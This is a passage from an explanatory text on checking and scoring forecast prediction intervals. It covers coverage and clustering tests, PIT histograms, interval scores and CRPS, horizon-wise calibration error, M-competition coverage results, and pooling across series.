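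Even banks, which have far more data, have difficulty checking whether their intervals are calibrated. They report value-at-risk, a loss that they expect to exceed on only 1% of days, which amounts to a one-sided 99% interval. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) describes the rule that regulators then used, under which a bank's capital requirement began to rise once losses exceeded the reported figure more than four times in 250 trading days. A bank whose losses were really expected to exceed that figure on 3% of days would still have four or fewer such losses about 13% of the time. Kupiec calculated that his test would detect such a bank 65% of the time with one year of daily data and about 90% with two. If the bank's profits and losses were normally distributed, its capital would be about 20% too low until the problem was detected.

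### Testing whether misses cluster

Intervals can miss at the right average rate and still be faulty. For example, fixed-width intervals are too narrow in volatile periods, so their misses cluster. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, objected that most of the literature tested only the average rate. Diebold (2018), in *Peter Christoffersen and Forecast Evaluation*, summarizes Christoffersen's insight that, for one-step forecasts, hits (outcomes inside the interval) must occur at the right average rate and be independent of one another.

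Here are the results of 20 forecasts with 80% intervals, in order:

0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0

Four of the 20 outcomes fell outside their intervals, which exactly matches the stated miss rate of 20%, so Kupiec's statistic is zero. To test whether misses cluster, the forecaster groups the 19 pairs of consecutive results by whether the first result was a hit or a miss.

| Previous forecast | Next one hit | Next one missed | Miss rate |
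|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 14 | 1 | 7% |
| Miss | 1 | 3 | 75% |

If misses were independent, the two miss rates would be about equal. Christoffersen's test compares how probable the data are with one common miss rate, 4/19, and with two separate rates. The log-probabilities are:

- one rate: 15 ln(15/19) + 4 ln(4/19) = −9.78
- two rates: 14 ln(14/15) + ln(1/15) + ln(1/4) + 3 ln(3/4) = −5.92

Twice the difference is 7.7, well above 3.84, so the misses cluster. Adding Kupiec's statistic to this one gives a joint test of the miss rate and independence, with a threshold of 5.99.

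These thresholds are also approximations for long records, but here the exact probability can be calculated. Four misses can fall among 20 forecasts in 4,845 ways, and all four are consecutive in only 17 of them, so independent misses would form this pattern with a probability of 0.35%. Weaker clustering would prove little, since four independent misses form one or two runs about 9% of the time. Wallis (2001), in *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts*, rewrote both tests as comparisons of observed and expected counts in tables like the one above, and calculated their exact distributions for small samples.

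Checking whether misses cluster requires enough misses to show a pattern. Forty calibrated 95% intervals produce only about two, so a forecaster with a short record should look for clustering at the 50% or 80% level, where misses are more common.

The clustering test also detects only a link between one forecast and the next. It would not detect Campbell's example of misses that depend on whether there was a miss a week earlier. A later test by Christoffersen and Pelletier uses the time between misses instead. In one setting it detected faulty intervals 46% of the time, compared with 28% for the original. The joint test can be weaker than the clustering test alone if the average miss rate is right. In another of Campbell's examples, the miss rate is 5% overall but 20% after a miss. With a year of daily data, the joint test detected this fault 50% of the time and the clustering test 56%.

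Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, measured the power of the count and joint tests on 250 simulated days with changing volatility. When a model wrongly assumed constant volatility at the correct average level, the count test rejected it 21% of the time and the joint test 25%. When a model's volatility estimates closely tracked the true values, the tests rejected it 5% and 7% of the time, barely above the false alarm rate. Failing to reject the second model was harmless because its intervals were nearly right. Failing to reject the first matters more, because a risk manager with a year of data would usually have kept a model that ignored changes in volatility.

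### Checking the whole distribution

Counting misses at one nominal level uses little of the information in the outcomes, because an outcome just inside the interval counts the same as one in the middle. A forecaster with a full forecast distribution can convert each outcome into its probability integral transform (PIT), the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below that outcome. Suppose the forecast for next year's growth is normal with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 3.0. An outcome of 2.0 has a PIT of 0.5, an outcome of −1.0 has a PIT of 0.16, and any outcome below the 95% interval has a PIT under 0.025.

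If the forecasts are right, an outcome has a 10% chance of falling below the 10% quantile, and so of having a PIT below 0.1. The same holds at every other level, so the PITs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, prove that the PITs of correct one-step forecasts are also independent of each other. Checking the PITs for both properties amounts to running the count and clustering tests for all possible intervals at once.

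They recommend plotting a histogram of the PITs, because a formal test that merely rejects gives no hint of what is wrong. The shape usually does:

| Shape of the PIT histogram | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| High at both ends, low in the middle | Forecast distributions too narrow |
| High in the middle, low at both ends | Too wide |
| Rising from left to right | Forecasts too low |
| Falling from left to right | Forecasts too high |
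| A bump in the middle and high ends | Tails heavier than the forecasts allow |

A flat histogram is necessary but not sufficient. Diebold and colleagues simulated 8,000 values of a series with heavy tails and changing volatility, and used the first half to prepare forecasts for the second. Forecasts from a standard normal distribution gave the last shape in the table, which they call a butterfly. They then used the overall distribution of the first 4,000 values as the forecast for every day. The histogram was almost perfectly flat, but the squared distances of the PITs from their average were strongly correlated from one day to the next, because the forecasts ignored the changes in volatility. Only a model with both heavy tails and changing volatility passed both checks.

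With a short record, the histogram must have few bins. Forty PITs in five bins average eight per bin, but even under perfect forecasts a single bin can easily hold anywhere from 4 to 13. A bin three times as high as its neighbour therefore does not prove that the forecasts are miscalibrated.

Using several levels raises power somewhat. Campbell simulated a year of daily returns and risk estimates from a model that assumed constant volatility. A test on the number of outcomes in four ranges of the distribution rejected the model 33% of the time, compared with 26% for Kupiec's test at the 1% level alone. But using several levels also requires the forecaster to be right about parts of the distribution that may not matter for the decision.

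### Why good coverage is not enough

A forecaster who knows nothing about the series can achieve 95% coverage by issuing an infinitely wide interval 19 times out of 20 and an extremely narrow one the rest of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious case, in which a model always forecasts the long-run distribution of the series, whatever has happened recently.

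A forecaster who always gives the range containing 95% of a series' long-run values would be right 95% of the time. In an AR(1) with φ = 0.95, though, those intervals would be 3.2 times as wide as they need to be for the next period. The number of misses would not reveal the problem, but their clustering would in a long enough record, because a persistent series that leaves the range stays out for a while.

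Forecasters also want sharpness, which measures how narrow the intervals are and depends only on the forecasts. Sharpness is useful only when the forecasts are calibrated, since anyone can make a wrong interval narrower. It makes sense to discard forecasts that fail the calibration checks and then prefer the sharpest of the rest. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) provide tools for checking both properties in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, and use them to rank forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm in the US Pacific Northwest.

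### The interval score

In practice, no set of intervals is perfectly calibrated, so forecasters need a way to trade a little coverage against width. The interval score does this with a single number. For an interval from l to u with a nominal level of 1 − α, and an outcome x, the score is

- u − l, if x is inside the interval
- (u − l) + (2/α)(l − x), if x is below it
- (u − l) + (2/α)(x − u), if x is above it

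Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so the penalty for a miss is 40 times the distance from the observed value to the nearest end of the interval.

Suppose the forecaster gives next year's growth a 95% interval of −3.9 to 7.9 log points, and a rival gives −1.0 to 5.0. Each repeats the same interval for five years, and growth turns out to be 3.1, −2.0, 1.2, 4.4 and 2.6. The wide interval contains all five values, so its average score is its width, 11.8. The narrow interval has a width of 6.0 but misses once by 1.0. That miss adds a penalty of 40, or 8.0 a year over the five years, which brings the average score to 14.0. Lower scores are better, so the narrow interval does worse.

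Five years are too few to settle the matter. Had growth in the second year been −1.5, the charge would have halved and the rival would have won with a score of 10.0. In the long run, if growth really is normal with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 3.0, the expected scores are:

| Interval, stated as 95% | True coverage | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 to 5.0 | 68% | 26.0 |
| −2.5 to 6.5 | 87% | 16.0 |
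| −3.9 to 7.9 | 95% | 14.0 |
| −5.5 to 9.5 | 99% | 15.5 |

The multiplier 2/α gives the correct interval the best expected score. Raising the upper limit by one unit adds 1 to the width and cuts the penalty by 2/α whenever the outcome lies above the limit. Raising the limit therefore improves the expected score until the chance of an outcome above it falls to α/2, which is 2.5% for a 95% interval. The baker's choice of how many bagels to make followed the same reasoning.

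A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) recommends such scores because they encourage careful and honest forecasts. Many penalties that seem natural are not proper. Lopez tried one that penalized each miss and its size but not the width of the interval. One of his models had the correct volatility but tails that were too heavy, so its limits were too cautious. In 1,000 simulations, the true model never scored better than this one.

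### The continuous ranked probability score

For a full forecast distribution, the usual counterpart is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If F(y) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below y, the score for an outcome x is

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

where 1{y ≥ x} is 0 for values of y below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. Rossi, Sekhposyan and Soupre (2020), in *Understanding the Sources of Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, explain it as the distance between the forecast and a perfect forecast, one that put all its probability on the value that occurred. The score has the same unit as the series, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error, as Gneiting notes, so it allows a direct comparison between point forecasts and distributions.

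If growth turns out to be −1.0, a point forecast of 2.0 scores 3.0. A normal forecast with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 1.0 scores 2.4, and one with standard deviation 3.0 scores 1.8. All three have the same centre, but the widest gave the most probability to values near the outcome. If growth turns out to be 2.5 instead, the normal forecast with standard deviation 1.0 scores better than the wider one, 0.3 against 0.7.

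For a continuous distribution, the CRPS is the integral of the interval scores of its central intervals over all nominal levels, with each score weighted by α/2. The weight is 0.25 for a 50% interval and 0.025 for a 95% interval. The interval score penalizes misses more heavily at high levels, which partly offsets the smaller weights, but the CRPS still depends mostly on the middle of the distribution. A planner who relies on the 95% limits should also compute the interval score at that level.

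Neither score measures only calibration. A forecaster with accurate point forecasts and slightly wrong intervals can score better than one with vague but well-calibrated intervals. Adler and colleagues found a dataset of blood glucose readings on which a score related to the CRPS favoured a poorly calibrated model. It therefore makes sense to report both a score, for comparing methods, and a direct measure of calibration, so that users can tell how far to trust the stated probabilities.

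### Calibration error, pooled and by horizon

The direct measure uses a set of quantile levels, usually 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. For each level τ, the forecaster finds the share of outcomes at or below the forecast τ quantile, and takes the absolute difference between that share and τ. The average of these differences is the probabilistic calibration error. It is 0 for perfect calibration and at most 0.5 with these nine levels. As a loose guide, Adler and colleagues treat values below 0.05 as good and above 0.15 as poor.

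Absolute differences don't show whether intervals cover too much or too little, so Adler and colleagues add a centred calibration error. It averages the stated probability minus the observed coverage over several central intervals. A positive value means the intervals cover too little on average.

When forecasts reach several periods ahead, the way of combining the horizons matters. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes two versions:

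- The **pooled calibration error** puts the forecasts for all horizons into one collection, finds the share of outcomes below each quantile, and averages the differences.
- The **horizon-wise calibration error** computes the error separately for each horizon, then averages the results. A stricter variant takes the error at the worst horizon.

Consider forecasts for one year and ten years ahead, with equal numbers of each:

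| Forecast quantile | Share of outcomes below it, one year ahead | Ten years ahead | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 16% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 96% | 84% | 90% |

The pooled calibration error is exactly zero, even though the 80% intervals cover 92% of outcomes at one year and 68% at ten years. The error at each horizon is (6 + 0 + 6)/3 = 4 percentage points, so the horizon-wise error is 0.04. The horizon gap is the difference between the pooled and horizon-wise errors.

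Calibration error pooled across horizons can never be larger than the horizon-wise error. In tests of 14 pretrained forecasting models on 55 datasets, the pooled error was smaller in 98% of cases, and the horizon-wise error was 40% larger on average. The calibration of official forecasts can also vary by horizon. In Wallis's study, the Bank of England's fan charts for inflation were well calibrated for the current quarter but less so for a year ahead, because the fans widened too quickly.

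A forecaster might try to repair the intervals by relabelling the quantiles. If 16% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile, that value becomes the 16% quantile, and a lower value becomes the new 10% quantile. The 2026 paper proves that a single relabelling for all horizons can remove the pooled error but must leave a horizon-wise error of at least half the original gap, or 2 percentage points in the example. Any change that widens the ten-year intervals also widens the one-year intervals, which are already too wide.

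Calibration errors can also cancel between high and low forecasts at the same horizon. To find these errors, the forecaster groups the forecasts by the predicted value of a quantile and checks the share of outcomes in each group that fall below their predicted quantiles, which takes even more data.

Calibration error has another weakness in short records, because chance alone makes it positive. With 40 independent outcomes, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average calibration error of about 0.05 across the nine levels. The same value from a few thousand forecasts would indicate a small but real fault.

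### Overlap, revisions and repeated attempts

Successive ten-year forecasts overlap, so one bad decade can put several outcomes in a row outside their intervals even if the model is correct. The binomial and clustering tests can then both give false alarms. Diebold and colleagues suggest splitting forecasts for h periods ahead into h separate sequences, each made of every h-th forecast, testing each at the 5%/h significance level, and rejecting the forecasts if any sequence fails.

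The growth series gives 19 two-year forecasts, which split into sequences of ten and nine. A sequence fails the test if three or more outcomes fall outside their 95% intervals. The 11 ten-year forecasts split into ten sequences, nine of which contain a single forecast, so calibration can't be tested at that horizon.

Statistical agencies often revise their first estimates of output, so a rolling-origin test on today's figures uses numbers that nobody had at the time of each forecast. This matters most for a random walk forecast, which carries any error in the latest value forward in full. If the error in first estimates were as large as a typical one-period shock, 95% intervals one period ahead would cover only about 83% of the final figures, but a test on revised data would still show 95% coverage. The remedy is to use the figures as they stood at each forecast date, which archives preserve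 for many official series, and to decide beforehand whether the first or the final estimate counts as the outcome.

**Choosing after the test.** Suppose a forecaster tries five methods on the same 40 forecasts and keeps one that passes. Each method has a true coverage of 87%, so each has a 39% chance of passing. If their misses were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be about 92%. In practice, the methods face the same outcomes and tend to miss together, so the chance is lower but still well above 39%. Chatfield complains that practitioners who get poor results from resampling tend to suppress them, which has the same effect on published evidence. The forecaster can choose the method on the earlier forecasts and use the later ones for a single final test, or at least report how many methods were tried. With only 20 forecasts, splitting them leaves too few for either choosing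 or testing, so it is better to fix the method in advance.

### When no test can be decisive

Suppose one of the 20 one-year forecasts from the growth series misses, which matches the 5% miss rate the forecaster stated. The 95% confidence interval for the true coverage still runs from about 75% to 99.9%. Publishing that range next to the observed coverage is more informative than reporting that the intervals passed a test.

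Passing a weak test should only slightly increase confidence that the intervals are calibrated. If a planner initially thought the intervals were equally likely to cover 95% or 87% of outcomes, seeing three or fewer misses in 20 would lower the probability of 87% coverage only from 50% to 43%.

The forecaster can also accept more false alarms. Rejecting 95% intervals after three misses in 20 forecasts instead of four raises the chance of wrongly rejecting well-calibrated intervals from 1.6% to 7.5%, but it raises the chance of detecting intervals that cover only 87% of outcomes from 26% to 49%. This is sensible if overconfidence has serious consequences, since a false alarm usually leads only to wider intervals.

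The sizes of the errors contain more information than the number of misses. The forecaster divides each one-period error by the standard deviation that the forecast stated, squares the results and adds them up. If the forecasts are right and the errors are normal and independent, the total for 20 forecasts exceeds 31.4 5% of the time. When the stated standard deviations are small enough to reduce coverage to 87%, this test detects the problem 54% of the time, twice as often as counting misses. The test assumes normal errors, so a single outlier can push the total over the limit, although an outlier that large is also a reason to reconsider the intervals.

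For long horizons, where there may be no outcomes at all, the forecaster can test the procedure on artificial records:

1. List several processes that could plausibly have produced the record, such as independent growth, growth with a correlation of 0.3 between years, and growth around a slowly drifting average.
2. Simulate many series from each process, 40 years for the record and 40 more for the future.
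3. Apply the whole procedure to the first 40 years of each series, including any choice of model.
4. Count how often the intervals contain the simulated outcome, separately for each process.

An interval may cover 95% of simulated outcomes under one process and 70% under another, and the record may not be enough to tell which process generated it. The forecaster can then widen the interval until its coverage is acceptable under all the listed processes, as Müller and Watson do for persistence, or publish the coverage for each. Simulation cannot reveal faults caused by something that all of these processes leave out. Finding those faults requires real outcomes, and the quickest way to collect more of them is to apply the same method to many series.

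## How often stated intervals have held

A researcher can check stated intervals against far more outcomes by using a large collection of series instead of a single record. The researcher hides the last few values of each series, forecasts them with the same automatic method, and counts how many fall inside the intervals. The best-known collections come from the M-competitions, forecasting contests that Spyros Makridakis began in 1982.

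### From fitting to forecasting

The first contest used 1,001 series, of which 617 were monthly, 203 quarterly and 181 yearly. In *Confidence intervals*, Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues (1987) used these series to count the values that fell outside the theoretical limits, both in the data used for fitting and in the forecast period. The share outside was close to the stated share in the fitting data, but much higher in the forecast period for the great majority of series, horizons and methods.

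Good coverage of the fitted data is limited evidence that the intervals are reliable, because the width of a standard interval is calculated from the same residuals. It does suggest that the normal distribution described those residuals reasonably well. If so, the extra misses in forecasting must come from parameter error, the wrong model or structural change.

*A State Space Framework for Automatic Forecasting Using Exponential Smoothing Methods*, a 2002 paper by Rob Hyndman and three co-authors, tested ETS models on data from the first and third M-competitions. ETS is a family of exponential smoothing models from which software picks one for each series. Hyndman later reported on R-bloggers that the nominal 95% intervals covered only 71% to 87% of the values held back, so 13% to 29% fell outside the intervals instead of 5%. If the errors were normal, their true standard deviation was 1.3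 to 1.85 times the one used to calculate the intervals.

Hyndman attributes the gap to the sources of error that the intervals leave out, but parameter error was probably not the main one. If a forecaster fits a linear model with three coefficients to 20 observations and makes no correction for having estimated them, forecast errors one period ahead are about 1.16 times as large as the residuals, and a nominal 95% interval covers about 91% of outcomes. For coverage to fall to 71%, either the horizon must be much longer relative to the record or the model must be wrong or outdated.

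In a 2020 review, Makridakis and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer software on all 4,004 series from the first and third contests. Coverage of nominal 95% intervals from automatic ETS and ARIMA models varied with the method, the collection and the horizon, falling as low as 76.8% and never exceeding 95%. It was lower on series from the first contest, in 1982, than on those from the third. ARIMA models did particularly badly, probably because the software must decide how many times to difference each series. Peter Ellis blamed that choice for most of the shortfall in his simulations.

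### What the M4 competition found

The M4 competition of 2018 was the first of the M competitions to score intervals as well as point forecasts. It had 100,000 series, and entrants submitted 95% intervals for each. *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) describes the data. Entrants forecast the 23,000 yearly series six years ahead, the 24,000 quarterly series eight quarters ahead, and the 48,000 monthly series 18 months ahead. The shortest yearly series had 13 observations. Weekly, daily and hourly series made up the remaining 5%.

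The table shows the absolute difference, in percentage points, between average coverage and 95%. A gap of more than 5 points means the intervals covered too little, because coverage cannot exceed 100%.

| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning entry (Slawek Smyl) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Second most accurate entry | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Automatic ETS, the benchmark | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
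| Entry by Fiorucci and Louzada | 16.4 | 5.6 | 2.8 |

The benchmark's yearly intervals covered about 84% of outcomes, while its quarterly and monthly intervals were close to their stated coverage. The entry by Fiorucci and Louzada ranked just behind the benchmark on the interval score and covered less than 79% of yearly outcomes. Makridakis and Petropoulos (2020) write in *The M4 competition* that they know of no earlier method that estimated uncertainty as precisely as the top two entries.

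The first of those two entries, which Smyl (2020) describes in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, used a neural network trained on many series at once to output a lower and an upper limit for each future period. The second, by a team from Spain and Australia, took a weighted combination of intervals from several standard methods, so neither entry took its widths from the error formula of a single fitted model. According to Makridakis and colleagues, the second team designed the weights to give the right coverage while also taking the intervals' width into account. On the older M1 and M3 data, this method covered 94.5% of outcomes on average.

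The gains came mostly in the yearly series. M4 ranked intervals by the interval score, divided by the average size of past changes so that series in different units could count equally. Smyl's score was 32% lower than the benchmark's for yearly series, but only 10% lower for quarterly and 13% for monthly ones. The second entry beat the benchmark by 21% on yearly series, was almost level on quarterly ones, and did slightly worse on monthly ones. For a monthly series, then, a standard automatic model's intervals are hard to improve on.

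#### Repairing the formula

A forecaster can also keep the usual formula and correct it. After entering the contest with one set of intervals, Castle and colleagues built a better set that allows for parameter error, uses a t quantile, and adds a margin that shrinks as the record gets longer. They chose the size of the margin separately for each data frequency, by holding back the end of each series and checking coverage there. Coverage of the new intervals was off by 0.2 points for yearly data, 0.6 for quarterly and 0.5 for monthly, and their interval scores were among the best.

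They did this after the contest results were public, so the comparison with the winners is not quite fair, although they tuned the margin on the original training data. They also found that coverage varied with the forecast dates. An average over thousands of series also hides the differences among them. Average coverage of 95% could mean that the intervals covered about 95% of outcomes for every series, or that they covered all outcomes for calm series and 85% for difficult ones.

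### Why yearly series do worst

Yearly records are usually short, so six years is a long way ahead relative to the data. Castle and colleagues treat 28 observations as representative. If a series of that length is a random walk with drift, the error in the estimated drift lowers the coverage of a 95% plug-in interval to about 92.5% in the sixth year.

Rare jumps lower coverage further. Makridakis and colleagues attribute low coverage partly to the assumption of normal errors, along with model and parameter uncertainty. Castle and colleagues checked this assumption on 630,515 yearly residuals and about two million quarterly ones. The normal distribution fitted well within two standard deviations of zero, but more residuals fell beyond that than it predicts.

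A simple process could reproduce the main features of the yearly data. Its growth rates are independent from year to year, but about one year in 100 has a jump more than five times the standard deviation of an ordinary shock. A 28-year record has a 76% chance of containing no such jump, in which case a forecaster would estimate the standard deviation from ordinary years alone. The chance of a jump within the next six years is about 6%, enough to lower the coverage of the six-year interval to about 92%, even if the drift is known.

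These two effects together explain at most about half of the benchmark's 11-point shortfall. The rest probably comes from the choice of model, because an automatic routine has only a few dozen yearly values to determine whether a trend exists and will continue.

In *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts* (2016), Ellis used the 4,004 series from the first and third contests and 1,311 tourism series. He confirmed an earlier finding that stated coverage is more accurate for data collected more often. Coverage also varied with the subject of the data. ETS intervals met or exceeded their stated coverage for monthly and quarterly tourism series, but only for monthly series in the third contest and not at any frequency in the first.

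He then tried a cautious way of combining an ETS and an ARIMA model, taking the lower of their two lower limits and the higher of their two upper limits. For seasonal data, this worked better than either model alone at the 95% level, but at the 80% level the intervals were too wide in the tourism and M3 data, though not in M1. For non-seasonal data, which includes every yearly series, even these intervals contained the actual values less often than stated, in all three collections and at both levels. One bad model with very wide intervals is also enough to spoil the combination.

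These collections cannot fully separate the effects of frequency, record length and horizon, because yearly series tend to be short, non-seasonal and forecast many years ahead. The simulations in earlier sections vary one factor at a time and show that record length and horizon both matter. Müller and Watson's tests on daily data show that persistence matters too.

### Contests that score quantiles

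Later contests required forecasts of more of the distribution than a single interval. The Global Energy Forecasting Competitions of 2014 and 2017 required all 99 percentiles. The later M5 uncertainty competition required nine quantiles, which gave the median and the limits of 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% intervals. *The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022) describes the data as 42,840 series of unit sales at ten Walmart stores in three US states, ranging from single products in single stores to total sales across all ten stores.

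Both contests scored each quantile with the pinball loss, which penalises errors on the two sides of a quantile at different rates. Suppose a forecaster states 100 units as the 97.5% quantile for a day's sales. The penalty is 0.975 × 20, or 19.5, if 120 units sell, and 0.025 × 20, or 0.5, if 80 sell. The forecaster minimises the expected penalty by stating a value that sales have a 97.5% chance of staying below. The penalties for the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles add up to exactly one fortieth of the 95% interval score, so M4 and M5 judged interval limits by the same principle.

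Coverage is harder to interpret for sales like these than for economic series, because many products sell nothing on most days. If a product has no sales on 60% of days, its 25% quantile is zero. A 50% interval from zero to the 75% quantile then covers at least 75% of outcomes, however good the forecaster is. High coverage on such series therefore doesn't show that forecasters were cautious, and M5's results are weak evidence about whether a 95% interval for 40 years of growth would hold.

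### Population and energy projections

Institutions often publish a central projection with a low and a high variant, and do not say how likely the outcome is to fall between them. Alexander Shlyakhter, a physicist at Harvard, worked with Daniel Kammen to compare such ranges with what happened. As described by Shlyakhter, in *Statistics of Past Errors as a Source of Safety Factors*, the method has three steps:

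1. Assume that the forecaster meant a 68% chance of the outcome falling between the low and high variants. Half the distance between them is then one standard deviation. If the central projection is not in the middle, use a separate standard deviation for each side.
2. Subtract the central projection from the actual value, and divide by the standard deviation.
3. Compare the share of large results with the share that a normal distribution would give.

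They applied this to the United Nations' 1972 population projections for 1985. There were 164 countries with more than 100,000 people, and they left out 31 with extreme errors, for example because of unexpected migration. They also tested American government projections of energy use and production in 1990, made in 1983, 1985 and 1987. Each set had 177 to 185 sectors, and they discarded about a quarter as too far off.

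Even after the exclusions, large errors were far more common than a normal distribution implies. Shlyakhter fitted the errors with a curve whose tails fall off much more slowly. The version that fits the population and energy data puts about a third of outcomes more than three standard deviations from the central projection, compared with 0.3% for a normal distribution. For measurements in nuclear physics, which he analysed in the same way, the figure is about 10%.

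The energy errors were roughly balanced between too high and too low, so overly narrow ranges were more of a problem than a shared bias. The 1987 projections had somewhat smaller errors than the 1983 projections, but their ranges were also narrower, so large surprises were about as common three years ahead as seven. Totals for broad parts of the economy were no more reliable, relative to their ranges, than projections for single sectors. Population projections for 37 industrialized countries did only a little better than the rest.

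The weak point is the assumption that the range from "low" to "high" had a 68% chance of containing the actual value. Shlyakhter notes that a higher figure would make the forecasters look worse and a lower one would make them look better. An agency could also reply that its variants were never probability statements. But people who used the projections had to treat the range as some kind of probability, and under almost any reading of "low" and "high", errors of three standard deviations should have been less common.

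He proposes widening the stated range by a safety factor based on past errors. For population and energy forecasts, a 95% interval would need to extend about eight of the forecaster's standard deviations on each side, four times as far as the usual formula gives.

### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England has published fan charts for inflation since 1996, and unlike the low and high variants, they come with probabilities. Their widths reflect both past forecast errors and the judgement of the committee that sets interest rates. Wallis found, in the study cited earlier, that the ranges for a year ahead were too wide, whereas intervals are usually too narrow. That finding came from a calm period for British inflation.

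In August 2021 the Bank expected inflation to peak at about 4%, but it reached 11.1% in October 2022. Successive forecasts cover overlapping periods, so one surge in inflation can make many of them miss. The misses are therefore weaker evidence against the stated probabilities than their number suggests, but they do show that intervals based on a calm record can leave out large shocks.

Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024 and recommended that it drop the fan charts. He argued that they had weak conceptual foundations, attracted little public attention, and conveyed little that the Bank could not say more directly. He preferred alternative scenarios, which show how different assumptions would change the outlook. The Bank's May 2025 report set out one scenario with weaker demand and another with more persistent inflation,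 alongside the main forecast.

Scenarios can show *why* a forecast might fail, which a shaded band cannot. But a scenario without a probability has no coverage, so nobody can check later whether the forecaster was overconfident. Readers may also take one scenario as the likely outcome, as Draper reports they did with the "plausible median case" in the 1980 oil forecasts. A central bank could avoid these problems by publishing scenarios along with a range and its probability, even if only in a table.

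### Whether honest intervals are too wide to use

Many users would object that an interval four times as wide as the usual one is useless. Makridakis and colleagues suggest that people prefer narrow ranges partly because they fear the unknown, and believing they can predict the future relieves that anxiety. But the objection also has a practical basis, since a manager who has to order stock or choose a budget needs a number, and a range that allows almost anything doesn't help in choosing one.

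The baker example from the first section shows how much a poor interval can help. True demand has a mean of 500 bagels and a standard deviation of 80. The table shows the average daily loss from shortages and leftovers if the baker bakes to the 93% quantile of demand but calculates it with the wrong standard deviation.

| What the baker believes | Bagels baked | Average loss a day |
|---|---|---|
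| Point forecast only | 500 | $48 |
| Standard deviation of 40, half the truth | 559 | $22 |
| Standard deviation of 80, correct | 618 | $16 |
| Standard deviation of 160, twice the truth | 736 | $24 |

An interval that is twice the right width costs the baker about as much as one that is half the right width, so the objection is right that unnecessary width is expensive. But even the worst of these intervals halves the loss from using the point forecast alone.

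Intervals that are too narrow do more damage when a decision is hard to reverse and the loss is concentrated in one tail. Suppose a planner can borrow against 40 years of growth. The plan gains 1 million dollars if output rises to more than 1.5 times today's level, and loses 10 million if it does not. With the plug-in interval, the chance of failure is about 2%, and the expected gain is 780,000 dollars. Allowing for parameter error raises the chance of failure to 7.5% and cuts the expected gain to about 175,000 dollars. If growth also has a correlation of 0.3 from year to year, the chance of failure is 14%, and the plan loses 540,000 dollars on average. The plan looks safe under the plug-in interval only because that interval leaves out both risks. People who invested on the basis of the 1980 oil forecasts made the same mistake on a larger scale.

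A user who finds an interval too wide can often ask for lower nominal coverage. With parameter error included, the 95% interval for the level in 40 years is 1.3 to 3.8 times today's. The 80% interval is 1.6 to 3.2 times, almost the same as the plug-in interval of 1.5 to 3.2, which is labelled 95% but covers 83%. A forecaster could therefore publish nearly the range the planner wanted and call it an 80% interval. That label still assumes that growth is independent from year to year. With a correlation of 0.3, the same range covers only about 69% of outcomes.

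## Using information from other series

The collections of series that researchers use to check intervals can also help to build them. One country's 40-year record gives no direct evidence of how much 40-year averages vary, because it contains only one, but the records of 20 similar countries provide 20 to compare. Combining the records, which statisticians call pooling, gives a better estimate of each country's growth rate and some idea of which rates are unusual. The gain depends on the countries being similar, which the forecaster has to judge partly from knowledge outside the data.

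### Pulling an estimate towards the group

The 40 growth rates in the running example average 2.0 log points a year, with a standard error of 0.47. Suppose 20 comparable countries have records of the same length and noisiness. Their averages centre on 1.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.69.

Part of that 0.69 is estimation error, because each country's average also has a standard error of 0.47. Variances add up, so the variance of the true rates is about 0.69² − 0.47², or 0.25, and their standard deviation is 0.5. Call this spread b. If the true rates are normally distributed, the best estimate for one country is a weighted average of its own record and the group:

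weight on the country's own average = b² / (b² + σ²/T)

Here σ²/T is 9/40, or 0.225, so the weight is 0.53. The estimated drift becomes 0.53 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 1.5, or 1.76 log points a year. This weighted averaging is called shrinkage, and it reduces the error variance of the estimate from 0.225 to 0.53 × 0.225, or 0.118.

The variance of the 40-year forecast error is 40 × 9 for future noise plus 40² × 0.118 for the drift, so the standard deviation is 23.4 log points instead of 26.8. The 95% interval for total growth is 70.5 ± 45.9 log points. The table shows how the result depends on the spread of true rates in the group.

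| Spread of true rates, b | Weight on own average | Estimated drift | Level after 40 years, 95% interval | Chance the level is at most 1.5 times today's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 22% | 1.6 | 1.3 to 2.9 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 1.8 | 1.3 to 3.2 | 10% |
| 1.0 | 82% | 1.9 | 1.3 to 3.5 | 8% |
| No pooling | 100% | 2.0 | 1.3 to 3.8 | 7.5% |

Pooling narrows the interval mainly by lowering its upper limit. The lower limit hardly moves, because the centre falls by about as much as the lower half shrinks. A planner worried about slow growth therefore has more reason to worry after pooling, even though the interval is narrower.

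Pooling helps most when the record is very short. With only ten years of data, the standard deviation of the 40-year error would be 42.4 log points without the group and 25.9 with it. Ten years of data plus a good group give a slightly more precise forecast than 40 years of data alone.

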